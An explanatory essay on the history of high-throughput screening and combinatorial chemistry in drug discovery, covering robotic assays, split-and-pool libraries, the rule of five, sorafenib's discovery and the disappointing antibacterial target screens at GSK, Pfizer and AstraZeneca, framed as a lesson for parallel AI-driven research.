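# High-throughput screening and combinatorial chemistry as a test of massively parallel research

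## How a small-molecule drug is found, and which steps were multiplied

High-throughput screening (HTS) uses automated equipment to run one biological test on a large collection of compounds, often hundreds of thousands or more. Combinatorial chemistry makes many compounds at once by joining sets of chemical building blocks in all combinations. Drug companies adopted both on a large scale in the 1990s, expecting that more compounds and faster tests would bring more new medicines. Making and testing compounds became far cheaper, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending kept falling until about 2010, a trend called Eroom's law, and has stayed roughly flat since. This episode is an unusually well-documented trial of massively parallel research, and a useful comparison for the AI agents that now run many machine-learning experiments at once.

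### From target to approved drug

These drugs are mostly small molecules, which patients can often swallow as a tablet, rather than large proteins such as antibodies. Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, which is the biological molecule (in most cases a protein) that the drug should act on. Biologists choose a target because some evidence links it to a disease. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of NaV1.7, a sodium channel. People with mutations that disable the channel are insensitive to pain, and people with mutations that overactivate it are oversensitive, so a compound that blocks it might work as a painkiller.

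The team then builds an assay, a laboratory test that scores a compound on one property, such as binding to the target. They run the assay on a compound library, the collection of molecules available for screening. Compounds that score well are called hits, though most hits are useless. A confirmed hit worth systematic chemical improvement becomes a lead. Chemists make and test hundreds of variants of their leads until one or two molecules look fit to give to people.

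Safety tests in animals come next, then three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety and dose, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II tries the drug in patients and gives the first serious evidence of whether it works. Phase III tests this again in large numbers of patients. A regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration) reviews the results. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, report a breakdown of the whole process that Steven Paul and colleagues published in 2010. The costs in that breakdown include what companies spent on failed projects.

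| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | Out-of-pocket cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to candidate | 4.5 years | 51% | $281 million, including animal tests |
| Preclinical (animal) tests | 1 year | 69% | counted in the row above |
| Phases I, II and III | 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years | 12.8% | $548 million |
| Review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% | $44 million |
| Whole process | about 14 years | 4.1% | $873 million |

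Including the cost of tying up capital for more than a decade raises the total to $1.778 billion. All such totals are rough estimates. A 2026 paper for investors, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, gives an average of $704 million and a range of published estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion.

The pass rates are also uncertain, at least for the early stages. Hughes and colleagues think that perhaps one small-molecule project in ten produces a candidate, far below the 51% in the table. Estimates for human trials agree more closely. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, which covers 2000 to 2015, found that 13.8% of programmes entering Phase I ended in approval, while two earlier studies had found 10.4% and 9.6%. Candidates fail most often in Phase II. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*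 reports that only 30.7% got through it in data for 2006 to 2015. Drugs that fail in Phases II and III most often do so because they do not help patients, although earlier tests had suggested they might. One analysis that Schuhmacher and colleagues cite attributes 56% of these failures to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety.

### How a robotic screen runs

Until about 1980 medicinal chemists relied mainly on tests in live animals. They had to make each compound by hand in gram quantities to have enough to dose the animals, and one laboratory made perhaps one to three compounds a week. Purified proteins and engineered cells made much smaller tests possible, because an isolated protein fits in a drop of liquid.

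A target-based screen scores compounds by their effect on one isolated target. A phenotypic screen scores them by a visible effect on whole cells or organisms, so it can find compounds that work in a way nobody had thought of. Robots can run both kinds, because cells also fit in a drop of liquid, but the screening boom of the 1990s relied mainly on target-based screens.

Many assays fall in between, with a chosen target inside a living cell. Hughes and colleagues describe one for a histamine receptor. Biologists engineer hamster cells to carry the receptor and aequorin, a jellyfish protein that gives off light when calcium rises. A compound that activates the receptor raises the calcium inside the cell, and the cell flashes. To find blockers, the screeners add histamine and look for cells that stay dark.

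The cells go into a microplate, a plastic tray with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells. In a 1,536-well plate, each well holds about 6 microlitres. A robot adds one library compound to each well, dissolved in a solvent and usually at a single concentration. In older systems, a central robot arm carried plates between machines and processed 40 to 100 plates per run. *A review of high-throughput screening approaches for drug discovery* (Armstrong, 1999) describes the assembly-line design that was then replacing these systems, in which each machine does one step and passes the plate to the next. Such a line finishes a plate every minute or two, or 750 to 1,000 plates a day.

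Some wells hold no library compound at all. On a 384-well plate, Hughes and colleagues set aside 16 wells for the background signal, 16 for the full signal and 16 for a standard drug at half strength. From the first two groups a computer works out a quality score for the plate, the Z′ factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ_full + σ_background) / |μ_full − μ_background|

Here μ is the average reading of a group of control wells and σ is the standard deviation of those readings. If the full signal averages 100 units and the background 10, each with a standard deviation of 5, Z′ is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Screeners rerun any plate that scores below 0.4. They also map the active wells, because true hits should be scattered at random and a cluster in the middle of the plate suggests an equipment fault.

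A high Z′ means that the assay separates its controls cleanly, but it doesn't measure whether acting on the target will help a patient. Hughes and colleagues list relevance to the disease among the requirements for an assay, but relevance has no such formula and can't be checked each day from the results on a plate.

In the aequorin assay, screens for blockers typically mark 2% to 3% of compounds as active, partly because anything that spoils the light signal looks like a blocker. A library of 500,000 therefore yields 10,000 to 15,000 apparent hits. Chemists then discard compounds that turn up as hits in screen after screen, group the rest by structure, and retest them over a range of doses, preferably from fresh samples, because compounds decay in the freezer. Hughes and colleagues remark that almost everyone in the field has a story of a potent hit whose activity disappeared when a chemist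 made the compound again. The remaining compounds go through a second assay that is slower but closer to how real tissue works.

### The bet of the early 1990s

Few companies worked on this scale in the late 1980s. According to the trade publication Scrip, the biotechnology company OSI built a screening robot and looked for drug companies to work with, few of which tested more than 10,000 compounds against a target. OSI took several years to make the robot reliable and, its executive Foulkes recalled, many more to persuade customers that testing more than 20,000 or 30,000 compounds was worthwhile. It argued that testing more compounds quickly gave the best chance of finding one that affected the target.

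The argument for screening more compounds rests on probability. If a fraction p of the compounds in a collection would work, the chance that a screen of N compounds includes at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If one compound in 100,000 would work, a screen of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, a screen of 100,000 has a 63% chance, and a screen of 500,000 has a better than 99% chance. On this view, a company that tests only 10,000 compounds wastes most of its targets. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the added compounds being as promising as the old ones and on the assay being able to recognise the right compound.

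*Patient-derived stem cells*, a review of drug discovery for brain diseases, traces high-throughput screening (HTS) to drug companies' wish to test all theoretical compounds against all human targets. It puts the number of compounds at about 100 million, and the full programme would have required around a trillion assays.

Chemistry soon became the bottleneck, because a robot could test thousands of compounds a week while a chemist might make only two. At an automation symposium in Boston in October 1996, Christopher Floyd and colleagues of British Biotech said that one-by-one synthesis "can no longer keep up" with automated assays, according to *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR* (1997). Two chemists from the Californian company Chiron described a synthesizer that turned a small set of cheap starting materials into mixtures of tens of thousands of new structures. Their colleague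 Walter Moos told the same meeting that automation was helping companies discover drugs "better, faster, and cheaper", and spoke of a "new wave of unprecedented productivity".

Joseph Mollica, chief executive of Pharmacopeia, a company whose business was making combinatorial libraries, predicted in 1996 that chemists would go from making tens of new compounds a year to nearly 100,000, at a fraction of the original cost. In *Drug, Biotech Firms Beginning To Embrace Combinatorial Chemistry*, an article in the magazine *The Scientist*, Brown reported that industry leaders expected the method to speed up product discovery, and explained that greater chemical diversity "boosts the chance" of a useful reaction with a target. Mollica and Moos both had a commercial interest in the method, but large drug companies shared their expectation and were hiring and retraining chemists because of it.

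### What became parallel and what stayed slow

The forecasts about inputs came true. Before the 1980s, one facility could screen between 10 and 100 compounds a week, according to Lab Manager's *Evolution of Ultra-High-Throughput Screening*. Pfizer's laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, began at 800 a week in 1986 and reached 7,200 by 1989, according to Pereira and Williams's *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007). By 1992 its screens supplied the starting compounds for about 40% of the company's discovery projects. Glaxo Wellcome's American site was only just giving up weighing out solid samples by hand when it introduced HTS in mid-1996. Within about a year it had sent more than 365,000 liquid samples to its screeners, according to the 1997 symposium's *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*. By 1999 Armstrong was describing rates above 20,000 compounds a week as ordinary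 and 100,000 a day as the next step.

In a 2012 analysis of the industry's productivity, Jack Scannell and colleagues estimated that combinatorial chemistry raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times through the 1980s and 1990s. Chemists had previously made one to three compounds a week, so the increase implies roughly 40,000 to 120,000 a year, about what Mollica had promised. Scannell's group also estimated that the cost of screening a library against a protein target fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. Most of that saving presumably came from shrinking the wells. Armstrong put the 1999 cost at around a dollar a well, which no company could comfortably pay at 500,000 compounds a week, and he thought cost, more than speed, was driving the move to denser plates.

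These gains came in two steps, making compounds for the library and testing them for the first time. Armstrong had already noticed that, as a result, a library took two or three months to screen, and many companies with working robots were now waiting for someone to develop the next assay or for medicinal chemists to improve the last set of hits.

Improving hits is slow because each round depends on the one before. In each round, called a design-make-test cycle, chemists use earlier results to choose compounds, then make and test them. Hughes and colleagues follow one project through several rounds. The first hits blocked the intended receptor but also interfered with 30 of 63 other receptors and transporters, and with the liver enzymes that break down drugs. The chemists suspected a chemical group that all the hits shared, altered it, and got more selective compounds. Some of the more potent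 compounds that followed acted on hERG, an ion channel that the heart needs to beat properly, and rats absorbed them poorly by mouth. After further changes, the team had a potent compound with much weaker action on hERG and good absorption in rats and dogs. Parallel synthesis can put more variants into each round, but chemists in the first round still can't know how compounds made in the third will behave in rats.

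Human trials are even slower. Phase III starts only after Phase II, and if a disease takes a year to respond to treatment, each trial takes at least a year. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an average of 6.4 years in clinical development for drugs approved between 2005 and 2009, and a median of 9.1 years for projects under way between 2008 and 2012. The two figures measure different things, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but they show no sign of a speed-up like the one in the screening laboratory. A company can run trials of ten drugs side by side, but it has to pay for all of them.

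Cheaper screening could save little by itself. The two or three months it takes are about 5% of the 4.5 years of discovery, and under 2% of the whole process. Even if all discovery and animal testing had become free, $592 million of the $873 million cost would have remained. If screening produced twice as many candidates of the same quality as before, companies could expect twice as many drugs, but they would also pay twice as much for trials, so the cost of each drug would hardly change. A large gain per dollar required better candidates, ones more likely to work in patients. It is much less obvious than the probability formula suggests that screening more compounds would produce them.

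## Combinatorial libraries of the 1990s, and sorafenib

When screening robots began to test compounds faster than chemists could make them, a method for making compounds in very large numbers was already about ten years old. Árpád Furka, a chemist at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, described it in a document notarized in 1982. Furka worked on peptides, short chains of amino acids, which chemists at the time made one by one. He proposed making several hundred or several thousand together, in roughly equal amounts, and testing the whole mixture. In *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding*, Furka (2021) recalls that drug researchers were enthusiastic about the method, but concedes that it did not bring the "cornucopia of new drugs" they expected.

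### Split-and-pool synthesis

The chemist builds the molecules on tiny plastic beads. *Particle-Based Microarrays of Oligonucleotides and Oligopeptides* gives their usual size as 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres across. Because the growing molecule stays attached to its bead, the chemist can add far more of each reagent than the reaction needs and then filter off what is left over. One round of the synthesis has three steps:

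1. Split the beads into equal portions, one for each building block.
2. Couple a different building block to each portion.
3. Pool the portions and mix them thoroughly.

Suppose there are 20 building blocks, such as the 20 common amino acids. The first round takes 20 reactions and gives 20 kinds of bead. After mixing, every new portion contains all 20 kinds, so each of the 20 reactions in the second round makes 20 products, for a total of 400. The third round adds each building block to all 400, making 8,000.

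| Rounds | Reactions so far | Compounds in the library | Compounds per reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 8,000 | 133 |
| 4 | 80 | 160,000 | 2,000 |

In general, b building blocks and r rounds give b^r compounds from b × r reactions. Making the 8,000 three-block compounds separately, with three couplings each, would take 24,000 reactions.

In each round, a bead is in only one portion and receives only one building block, so all the molecules on it end up with the same sequence. The pooled batch contains thousands of compounds, but each bead carries just one, so a library can't contain more compounds than beads. In practice it needs several times as many beads as compounds, because the beads fall into the portions at random. With 8,000 beads for 8,000 possible compounds, chance would leave out about 37% of the compounds, and with 24,000 beads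 about 5%.

### Identifying the active compound

After the last round, the chemist has every combination but doesn't know which one each bead carries. One solution, already in Furka's 1982 document, is to remake smaller and smaller parts of the library, which chemists call deconvolution.

In the 8,000-compound example, the chemist sets aside some beads from every portion before each pooling step and doesn't pool the 20 portions after the third round. Each of these portions has a known third block and contains all 400 combinations of the first two. The chemist cuts the molecules off the beads and tests the 20 mixtures. If the mixture ending in block 7 is the most active, the chemist takes the beads saved from the second round, where each portion has a known second block, couples block 7 to all of them, and tests the resulting 20 mixtures of 20 compounds. If block 12 does best, the chemist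 adds block 12 and then block 7 to the beads saved from the first round, which gives 20 single compounds to test. The search takes 60 tests and 60 further reactions, whereas testing the compounds one at a time would take 8,000 tests.

Chemists have used the procedure to find which molecules an enzyme prefers to cut. *A Peptidomimetic Fluorescent Probe to Detect the Trypsin β2 Subunit* describes a library made from 18 building blocks. The chemists held back 15% of the beads for later rounds of resynthesis.

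Deconvolution can fail because a test on a mixture measures the combined effect of everything in it. A mixture of a few hundred weak compounds can score higher than one containing a single strong compound, leading chemists to pursue the wrong mixture.

The other solution is to test the beads individually. Researchers soak them in a solution of the target protein, labelled with a fluorescent dye, and pick out the beads that glow. If the molecule on a glowing bead is a peptide, they can read its sequence directly. For other molecules, chemists add tags in each round to record which building block the portion received. Furka describes a scheme by Ohlmeyer and colleagues that used 18 small halogen-containing molecules as tags. Each building block is identified by which tags are present and which are absent, so five tags can distinguish 32 building blocks, and 15 can record three rounds of 20.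 The chemist cuts the tags off an active bead and identifies them by gas chromatography to learn how the compound was put together. Chemists later used DNA strands as tags, which made far larger libraries practical.

### The companies and their customers

The first libraries consisted of peptides, because a single reliable reaction joins any amino acid to any other. *Drug Design*, a review of methods in the field, explains that chemists had to extend the technique to other kinds of bond before they could make other kinds of molecule. This mattered commercially, since the gut digests most peptides and few work as tablets.

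Small companies did much of the early work on combinatorial libraries. According to BioCentury's *Reinventing chemistry*, they made libraries of peptides, of peptide-like chains called peptoids, and of benzodiazepines, the family that includes Valium. They solved the practical problems but had no monopoly on the approach, and their customers soon learned to make their own libraries. Many customers also bought the suppliers. Glaxo acquired Affymax, and Eli Lilly acquired Sphinx Pharmaceuticals.

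In a magazine column, *Derek Lowe investigates the comeback combinatorial chemistry has made in the field*, the medicinal chemist recalls someone seriously trying to persuade him that all of medicinal chemistry would become combinatorial chemistry. Suppliers offered hundreds of thousands or millions of compounds that no one had tested, and suggested that a company that stayed with its old collection was missing something important.

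Genome research strengthened the case. György Dormán, former chief scientific officer of the Hungarian library maker ComGenex, writes in *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (2022) that work on the human genome was expected to supply between 1,000 and 3,000 new drug targets, each of which would need compounds to act on it. As late as 2001, *Combinatorial chemistry. Facing the challenge of chemical genomics* described the aim of drug discovery as replacing the sequential approach with a parallel one.

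Some companies gave up older sources of compounds in favour of combinatorial libraries, which seemed better suited to robotic screening. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* reports that many large firms closed their natural-product programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that many disbanded or sold their collections of extracts from plants and microbes. Extracts kept yielding compounds that chemists already knew, and the new compounds were often hard to make in quantity.

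### What the early libraries yielded

Screening campaigns on the new libraries mostly found nothing. Lowe writes that hit rates were significantly lower than for the collections companies' own chemists had built up over the years. He gives no figures, but Dormán, who worked on the suppliers' side, agrees that hit rates were low and says that most of the libraries consisted of inactive compounds.

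The hits that did appear often failed on retesting, partly because the samples were impure. Farah Mavandadi of Biotage, which sells equipment to chemists, told Otrompke that early samples were 45% to 85% pure (*Medicinal chemistry makes a comeback*, 2007). Several imperfect steps in a row would be expected to produce such figures. If each of three couplings works 77% of the time, 46% of the molecules have the intended structure, and if each works 95% of the time, 86% do. Filtering removes leftover reagents, but a molecule that missed a coupling stays on the bead with the others. A screener who saw activity in such a sample couldn't be sure that the compound on the label had caused it. Some suppliers also delivered several compounds in each well, which Lowe says they at first presented as an advantage.

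Many of the confirmed hits were molecules that chemists didn't want to work on. David Rees had promoted combinatorial chemistry inside large drug companies before he moved to Astex, which screens small collections of very small molecules. He told Patricia Dimond, for an article in the biotechnology magazine *GEN*, that combinatorial chemistry tended to produce heavy, greasy compounds, which "tend not to make good drugs". Rees was by then selling an alternative, but Lowe and Dormán make the same complaint.

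The molecules are heavy partly because every round that multiplies the library also adds a building block to each molecule in it. A hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton, and most tablets contain molecules of less than 500. Three blocks of 200 daltons each come to nearly 600. A fourth round would make the library 20 times as large, but it would also push almost every compound further above the usual weight range for oral drugs.

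The libraries were also much less varied than their size suggested. Chemists typically took one core structure and attached thousands of combinations of side pieces to it. William Marshall, an executive at the research supplier Dharmacon, told the journalist Patrick McGee that companies built very large collections this way but "there wasn't much true diversity" in them. Suppliers also tended to use the same few easy reactions, so a company that bought from several of them could end up with several versions of nearly the same library. Lowe sums up the early output as every amide of every piperazine, which means that chemists repeatedly made one common type of bond on the same common ring.

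This undermines the probability argument for large screens, which treats each compound as a separate draw with the same chance of success. If the compounds in a new library are only a tenth as likely to work as those in the old collection, 500,000 of them can be expected to produce no more successes than 50,000 old ones. Near-copies are worse because they succeed or fail together. If a core structure doesn't fit the target, all 8,000 compounds built on it may be useless, and screening them is closer to one draw than to 8,000. They still cost money to test, and Klaus Mueller of Roche told Otrompke that a full screen of a million compounds cost millions of dollars.

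People in the field disagreed about how much the chemistry was to blame. Furka puts part of the blame on the difficulty of identifying active compounds in mixtures. That can't be the main explanation, because by 2000 most new libraries were made in separate reaction vessels with one known compound in each, and Dormán reports that success rates had still not improved by the end of that decade. John Schwab of the US National Institutes of Health told McGee he suspected that the screens were at fault, since companies chose targets partly on financial grounds and might have ruled out good opportunities. Poor targets would reduce the number of drugs from every kind of compound, but if Lowe is right, the old collections did better than the new libraries in the same companies' screens. Schwab himself accepted that the companies had been exploring "the same pockets of diversity space".

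### The rule of five, and smaller libraries

In 1997 Christopher Lipinski, a chemist at Pfizer, published with colleagues a rule of thumb for spotting compounds that the body would absorb poorly when swallowed. Trouble is likely, they found, if a compound breaks more than one of four limits:

- a molecular weight of no more than 500 daltons
- a logP of no more than 5
- no more than 5 hydrogen-bond donors
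- no more than 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors

LogP measures how greasy a compound is. A compound with a logP of 5, shaken with an oily solvent and water, ends up 100,000 times more concentrated in the solvent than in the water. Hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors are the parts of a molecule that bind to water, and a molecule with too many of them has difficulty passing through a cell's fatty membrane. The rule gets its name because all four limits are multiples of five.

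A computer can check the rule from a drawing of the molecule, so chemists could apply it to a planned library before making anything. Rees says that combinatorial chemists had often gone outside Lipinski's limits, and that with hindsight "it wasn't such a smart idea". Companies added other filters, for example to remove near-duplicates and compounds likely to be toxic. The weight limit in effect restricts combinatorial synthesis to two or three rounds, so a larger library requires more building blocks per round or more core structures.

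The rule deals only with absorption, so a compound can satisfy it and still do nothing useful. Some good drugs also break it. Lipinski excluded from it natural products and other molecules that the body's transport proteins carry into cells. Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, complain that synthetic chemists still overlook this exception. They cite 26 drugs approved between 1981 and 2011 that came from natural structures and break the rule, and a dozen more recent drugs that patients take by mouth despite molecular weights between 531 and 894 daltons.

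Libraries shrank as chemists became more selective. By 2000 most combinatorial chemists had moved to parallel synthesis, in which each compound forms in its own vessel. Unlike split-and-pool, this method needs at least 8,000 vessels to make 8,000 compounds, but the chemist knows what is in each vessel and can purify it. By 2007, according to Mavandadi, a typical group made between 20 and 100 compounds in each round of synthesis, at much higher purity than before. Newman and Cragg describe a lasting move towards focused libraries of roughly 100 to 3,000 compounds, often modelled on natural products. Marshall told McGee that chemists were making fewer compounds in total but using more skeletons, and making many close variants of a skeleton only after it had produced a lead.

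Dormán dates the peak in publications on combinatorial chemistry to 2002 and 2003. He writes that the term then became somewhat embarrassing, and that practitioners renamed their field "high-throughput synthesis". Good large libraries remained difficult to design. In *The rise, fall and reinvention of combinatorial chemistry*, Kodadek (2011) wanted libraries with varied molecular skeletons, more three-dimensional shapes and good behaviour in the body, all made from cheap building blocks with easy reactions. He warned that meeting these demands together would not be easy.

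### Sorafenib, from the first screen to approval

Sorafenib, a cancer drug that Bayer sells as Nexavar, shows how a combinatorial library could help chemists who already had something to build on. Its intended target was Raf-1, a kinase, or enzyme that passes on signals by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins. Raf-1 belongs to a chain of proteins that triggers cell division, and in many tumours a mutation keeps this chain active. Researchers had also found that shutting down the gene for Raf-1 slowed the growth of human lung, breast and ovarian tumours in mice.

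Bayer and the biotechnology company Onyx were working together on this chain of proteins by 1994, and in 1995 they began a high-throughput screen for compounds that block Raf-1. The screen produced a weak hit from a class of compounds called ureas. The chemists then tracked their progress by the IC50, the concentration of a compound that cuts the enzyme's activity by half, so a lower IC50 means a more potent compound.

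| Compound | How the chemists reached it | IC50 on Raf-1 (micromolar) | Gain in potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening hit | High-throughput screen | about 17 | |
| Improved first series | Ordinary variation of the hit | 1.7 | 10-fold |
| Lead for a second series | Combinatorial synthesis | 0.54 | about 3-fold |
| Sorafenib | Further medicinal chemistry | 0.012 | 45-fold |

Potency rose about 1,400-fold in all, and the combinatorial step contributed the smallest of the three gains. That step mattered because it produced a new structure, which the chemists described as a breakthrough lead. The compound became the starting point for a second series of ureas that they could develop much further.

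Ureas suit this kind of search because they have a central link with a piece attached at each end. A chemist who varies one end at a time, with 30 candidate pieces for each, makes about 60 compounds and has to hope that the best pieces found separately are also the best pair. Making every combination takes 900 compounds, but it can find pairs that work well together even though neither piece looks promising with the original partner. The library is large by a chemist's standards but much smaller than those promoted in the 1990s, and every member resembles a molecule already known to block the target.

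Most of the remaining work was ordinary medicinal chemistry. Wilhelm and Chien (2002), in *BAY 43-9006*, titled with sorafenib's laboratory code, write that the compound emerged from a large optimization programme. The team selected it because it was potent and left most other kinases alone. Properties other than potency also needed work, and Khire, Bankston and colleagues (2004), in *Omega-carboxypyridyl substituted ureas as Raf kinase inhibitors*, describe how altering an amide group made the compounds more soluble in water. Lowinger, Riedl and colleagues, chemists on the project, credit a combination of medicinal and combinatorial chemistry in their summary, *Design and Discovery of Small Molecules Targeting Raf-1 Kinase*.

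Human trials began around 2000. The Phase II trial in kidney cancer was unusual in first giving all 202 patients sorafenib. The researchers then randomly assigned those whose disease was stable to continue or switch to a placebo. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 24 weeks for those who continued and 6 weeks for those on placebo, according to *Molecular targeted therapy in advanced renal cell carcinoma*. In Phase III, the median was 5.5 months on sorafenib and 2.8 months on placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for advanced kidney cancer in December 2005, about 11 years after the project's first screening work.

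The Bayer and Onyx chemists had been optimizing against Raf-1, but later tests showed that sorafenib also blocks several other kinases, which the screen had not measured. These include receptors that tumours use to recruit blood vessels, and blocking them may explain much of the drug's benefit in kidney cancer. This part of the chemists' success probably owed something to luck.

### Counting the drugs that came from libraries

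David Newman and Gordon Cragg, both formerly of the US National Cancer Institute, have surveyed the origins of new drugs at intervals since 1997. Among other things, they count the approved drugs that are "de novo" products of combinatorial chemistry, meaning that a library supplied the original active structure. They found none for 1981 to 2002. In their 2007 survey, *Natural products as sources of new drugs over the last 25 years*, they found one, sorafenib.

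The sixth edition, from March 2020, covers 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between January 1981 and September 2019. Its summary counts two de novo combinatorial drugs and calls one of them "a little speculative", while its main text lists three. The difference appears to depend on how a combinatorial drug is defined. The main text lists sorafenib, ataluren, which European regulators approved in 2014, and vemurafenib, a cancer drug from 2011 whose makers started by screening small molecular fragments. Newman and Cragg describe this approach as a variation on combinatorial chemistry, but the summary counts a fragment-based drug separately. A newer survey, *Natural product-derived compounds in clinical trials and drug approvals* (2026), covers 579 approvals but counts drugs that came from natural products, so it doesn't update the combinatorial total.

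Three drugs out of 1,881 is less than 0.2%. Many companies had stopped looking for natural products, yet Newman and Cragg class 62 of the 185 small-molecule cancer drugs approved since 1981 as natural products or close derivatives of them. The percentage is somewhat unfair to combinatorial chemistry, because the 1,881 include vaccines and proteins, which no chemical library could have produced. They also include more than two decades of drugs approved before the libraries of the 1990s could have had much effect, given how long development takes. And the survey relies on what companies disclose about where their drugs came from, so it may have missed some. But even a tenfold undercount would leave only about 30 drugs from an approach that its promoters expected to take over medicinal chemistry.

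A more serious objection is that the survey counts only drugs discovered de novo through combinatorial chemistry, and leaves out those it helped improve. Sorafenib itself fits the de novo category badly, since a screen had already found a urea that blocked Raf-1, and chemists made the combinatorial library to improve on it. Newman and Cragg agree that chemists have used combinatorial techniques to optimize many recently approved drugs, and write that once someone has found an active skeleton, the ability of combinatorial chemistry to improve it is "without par".

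Parallel synthesis has become ordinary laboratory practice. David Pleynet of TorreyPines Therapeutics, a small company working on Alzheimer's disease, told Otrompke in 2007 that his equipment could set up 384 reactions at a time and was a very cost-efficient way to find leads. Martyn Deal, in slides from 2011, cites chemists at Bristol-Myers Squibb who found that making compounds in parallel yields more information per cycle. *Chemistry at the speed of sound* (2023) described an automated system that builds compounds on 16 different skeletons in a single 1,536-well plate.

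In this role, the method lets chemists test more compounds in each design-make-test cycle. A chemist who makes 50 variants of a lead at once can learn in one round what might otherwise take many rounds, and can discover that two changes work well only in combination.

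## Antibacterial screening at GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca

Sorafenib began with one screen that found a usable hit, which is weak evidence of how often such screens work. Antibacterial research gives a better estimate, because three large companies ran much the same experiment almost 200 times and their results later became public.

The screens grew out of genome research. Biologists completed the first genome sequence of a bacterium in 1995, and companies could then list every protein that a bacterium makes. Bacteria looked like an ideal case for target-based screening. Many human diseases have no single known cause, but a bacterium dies if it loses any one of its essential proteins, and biologists can identify these proteins by disabling genes one at a time. A compound that blocks an essential protein with no close human counterpart should cure the infection without harming the patient.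 Payne, Gwynn and colleagues (2007), in *Drugs for bad bugs*, recall that several companies, including their employer GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), returned to antibiotics with this plan.

### Seventy screens and five leads

GSK evaluated more than 300 bacterial genes over seven years and found 160 essential, according to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*. Between 1995 and 2001 the company, counting the firms that merged to form it, ran 70 high-throughput screens. Of these, 67 were on isolated targets, mostly enzymes, and three were on whole bacteria, according to So, Gupta and colleagues (2011) in *Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics*. Only 16 of the 70 gave hits, and five gave a lead. Screens normally produce thousands of apparent hits, so presumably none from the other 54 survived retesting.

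The five leads each blocked a different enzyme. Peptide deformylase trims newly made proteins, FabI and FabH help build the fatty acids in bacterial membranes, and the other two attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the cell's protein-making machinery. Work on FabI went much as the planners had hoped. Miller, Seefeld and colleagues (2002) describe in *Discovery of aminopyridine-based inhibitors of bacterial enoyl-ACP reductase (FabI)* how a screen of GSK's collection found several small molecules that blocked the enzyme, and how they then improved these molecules through repeated rounds of chemistry.

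At Armstrong's 1999 figure of about a dollar a well, a screen of 500,000 compounds would have cost half a million dollars. Seventy such screens would have cost $35 million, or $7 million per lead.

In 2014 slides titled *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development*, Patrick Vallance, then GSK's head of drug research, compared the five leads with an industry average. He put the usual success rate for finding leads at 80% across all disease areas. At that rate, GSK's 70 attempts would have produced 56. The comparison is rough because the average covers the whole industry rather than GSK's other projects, and five is a small number. But with five successes in 70 attempts, the underlying rate is unlikely to be above about 16%, so bad luck can't explain the gap.

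Leads were also harder to turn into drugs. So and colleagues, including David Payne of GSK, multiplied the success rates of all the stages and estimated that one antibiotic with a new mechanism would take 2,066 screens. The average in other disease areas was 24 screens per drug launched. If Vallance's 80% applies to those areas, 24 screens give about 19 leads, while 2,066 antibacterial screens at GSK's rate give about 148. An antibacterial screen was therefore about 11 times less likely to produce a lead, and each lead was about eight times less likely to become a drug. At half a million dollars each, 2,066 screens would cost about $1 billion, more than the $873 million average total cost of a drug before financing.

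### Pfizer and AstraZeneca

Pfizer ran 62 screens and got four leads, a rate of 6.5%, according to Paul Miller, who worked there and shared the figure privately. Pfizer had a different compound collection and chose its own targets, so GSK probably wasn't just unlucky with its library. Pfizer's screens also included both enzyme and whole-cell tests, so a partial switch to live bacteria evidently didn't solve the problem.

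AstraZeneca started its own series as GSK's was ending. It ran 65 campaigns between 2001 and 2010, according to Süssmuth, Kulike‐Koczula and colleagues (2025) in *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*. Ruben Tommasi and colleagues published the results in 2015 in *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery*. In the 2024 newsletter *48,015 → 0*, the antibiotic specialists John Rex and Patricia Bradford list that paper beside GSK's as evidence of how hard it is to find a new antibiotic. *Antibacterial Discovery* (2020) also groups the two companies' experiences and reports little enthusiasm for trying the approach again. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* (2024) goes further, stating that two decades of high-throughput tests on isolated bacterial targets had produced no clinical candidates.

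### Getting into the cell and staying there

A dissolved compound can reach an isolated enzyme directly, but to reach the same enzyme in a living bacterium it must first get into the cell. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* (2023) reports that the screening campaigns of the late 1990s and early 2000s found many potent inhibitors that failed to kill bacteria because they couldn't get in or because the cell pumped them out again.

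The difficulty is greatest with Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli* and many of the most drug-resistant hospital infections. These bacteria have two membranes that admit nearly opposite kinds of molecules. Compounds cross the outer membrane mostly through water-filled pores, which best admit small molecules that are charged or mix well with water. The inner membrane is fatty, so greasy, uncharged molecules cross it most easily. Pumps then expel many of the compounds that get through both.

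Lynn Silver, a microbiologist who looked for antibiotics at Merck for many years, argues in the slides *Challenges in Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that the field had no general rules for getting compounds into these cells. From the drugs that enter by diffusion, Silver tentatively infers a narrow range: a weight under 500 daltons, a charge of −1 to 0, and a logD between −1 and 2. LogD is logP adjusted for the molecule's charge. The two are equal for uncharged compounds, so the rule of five, with its logP limit of 5, allows uncharged molecules up to 1,000 times greasier than Silver's upper limit.

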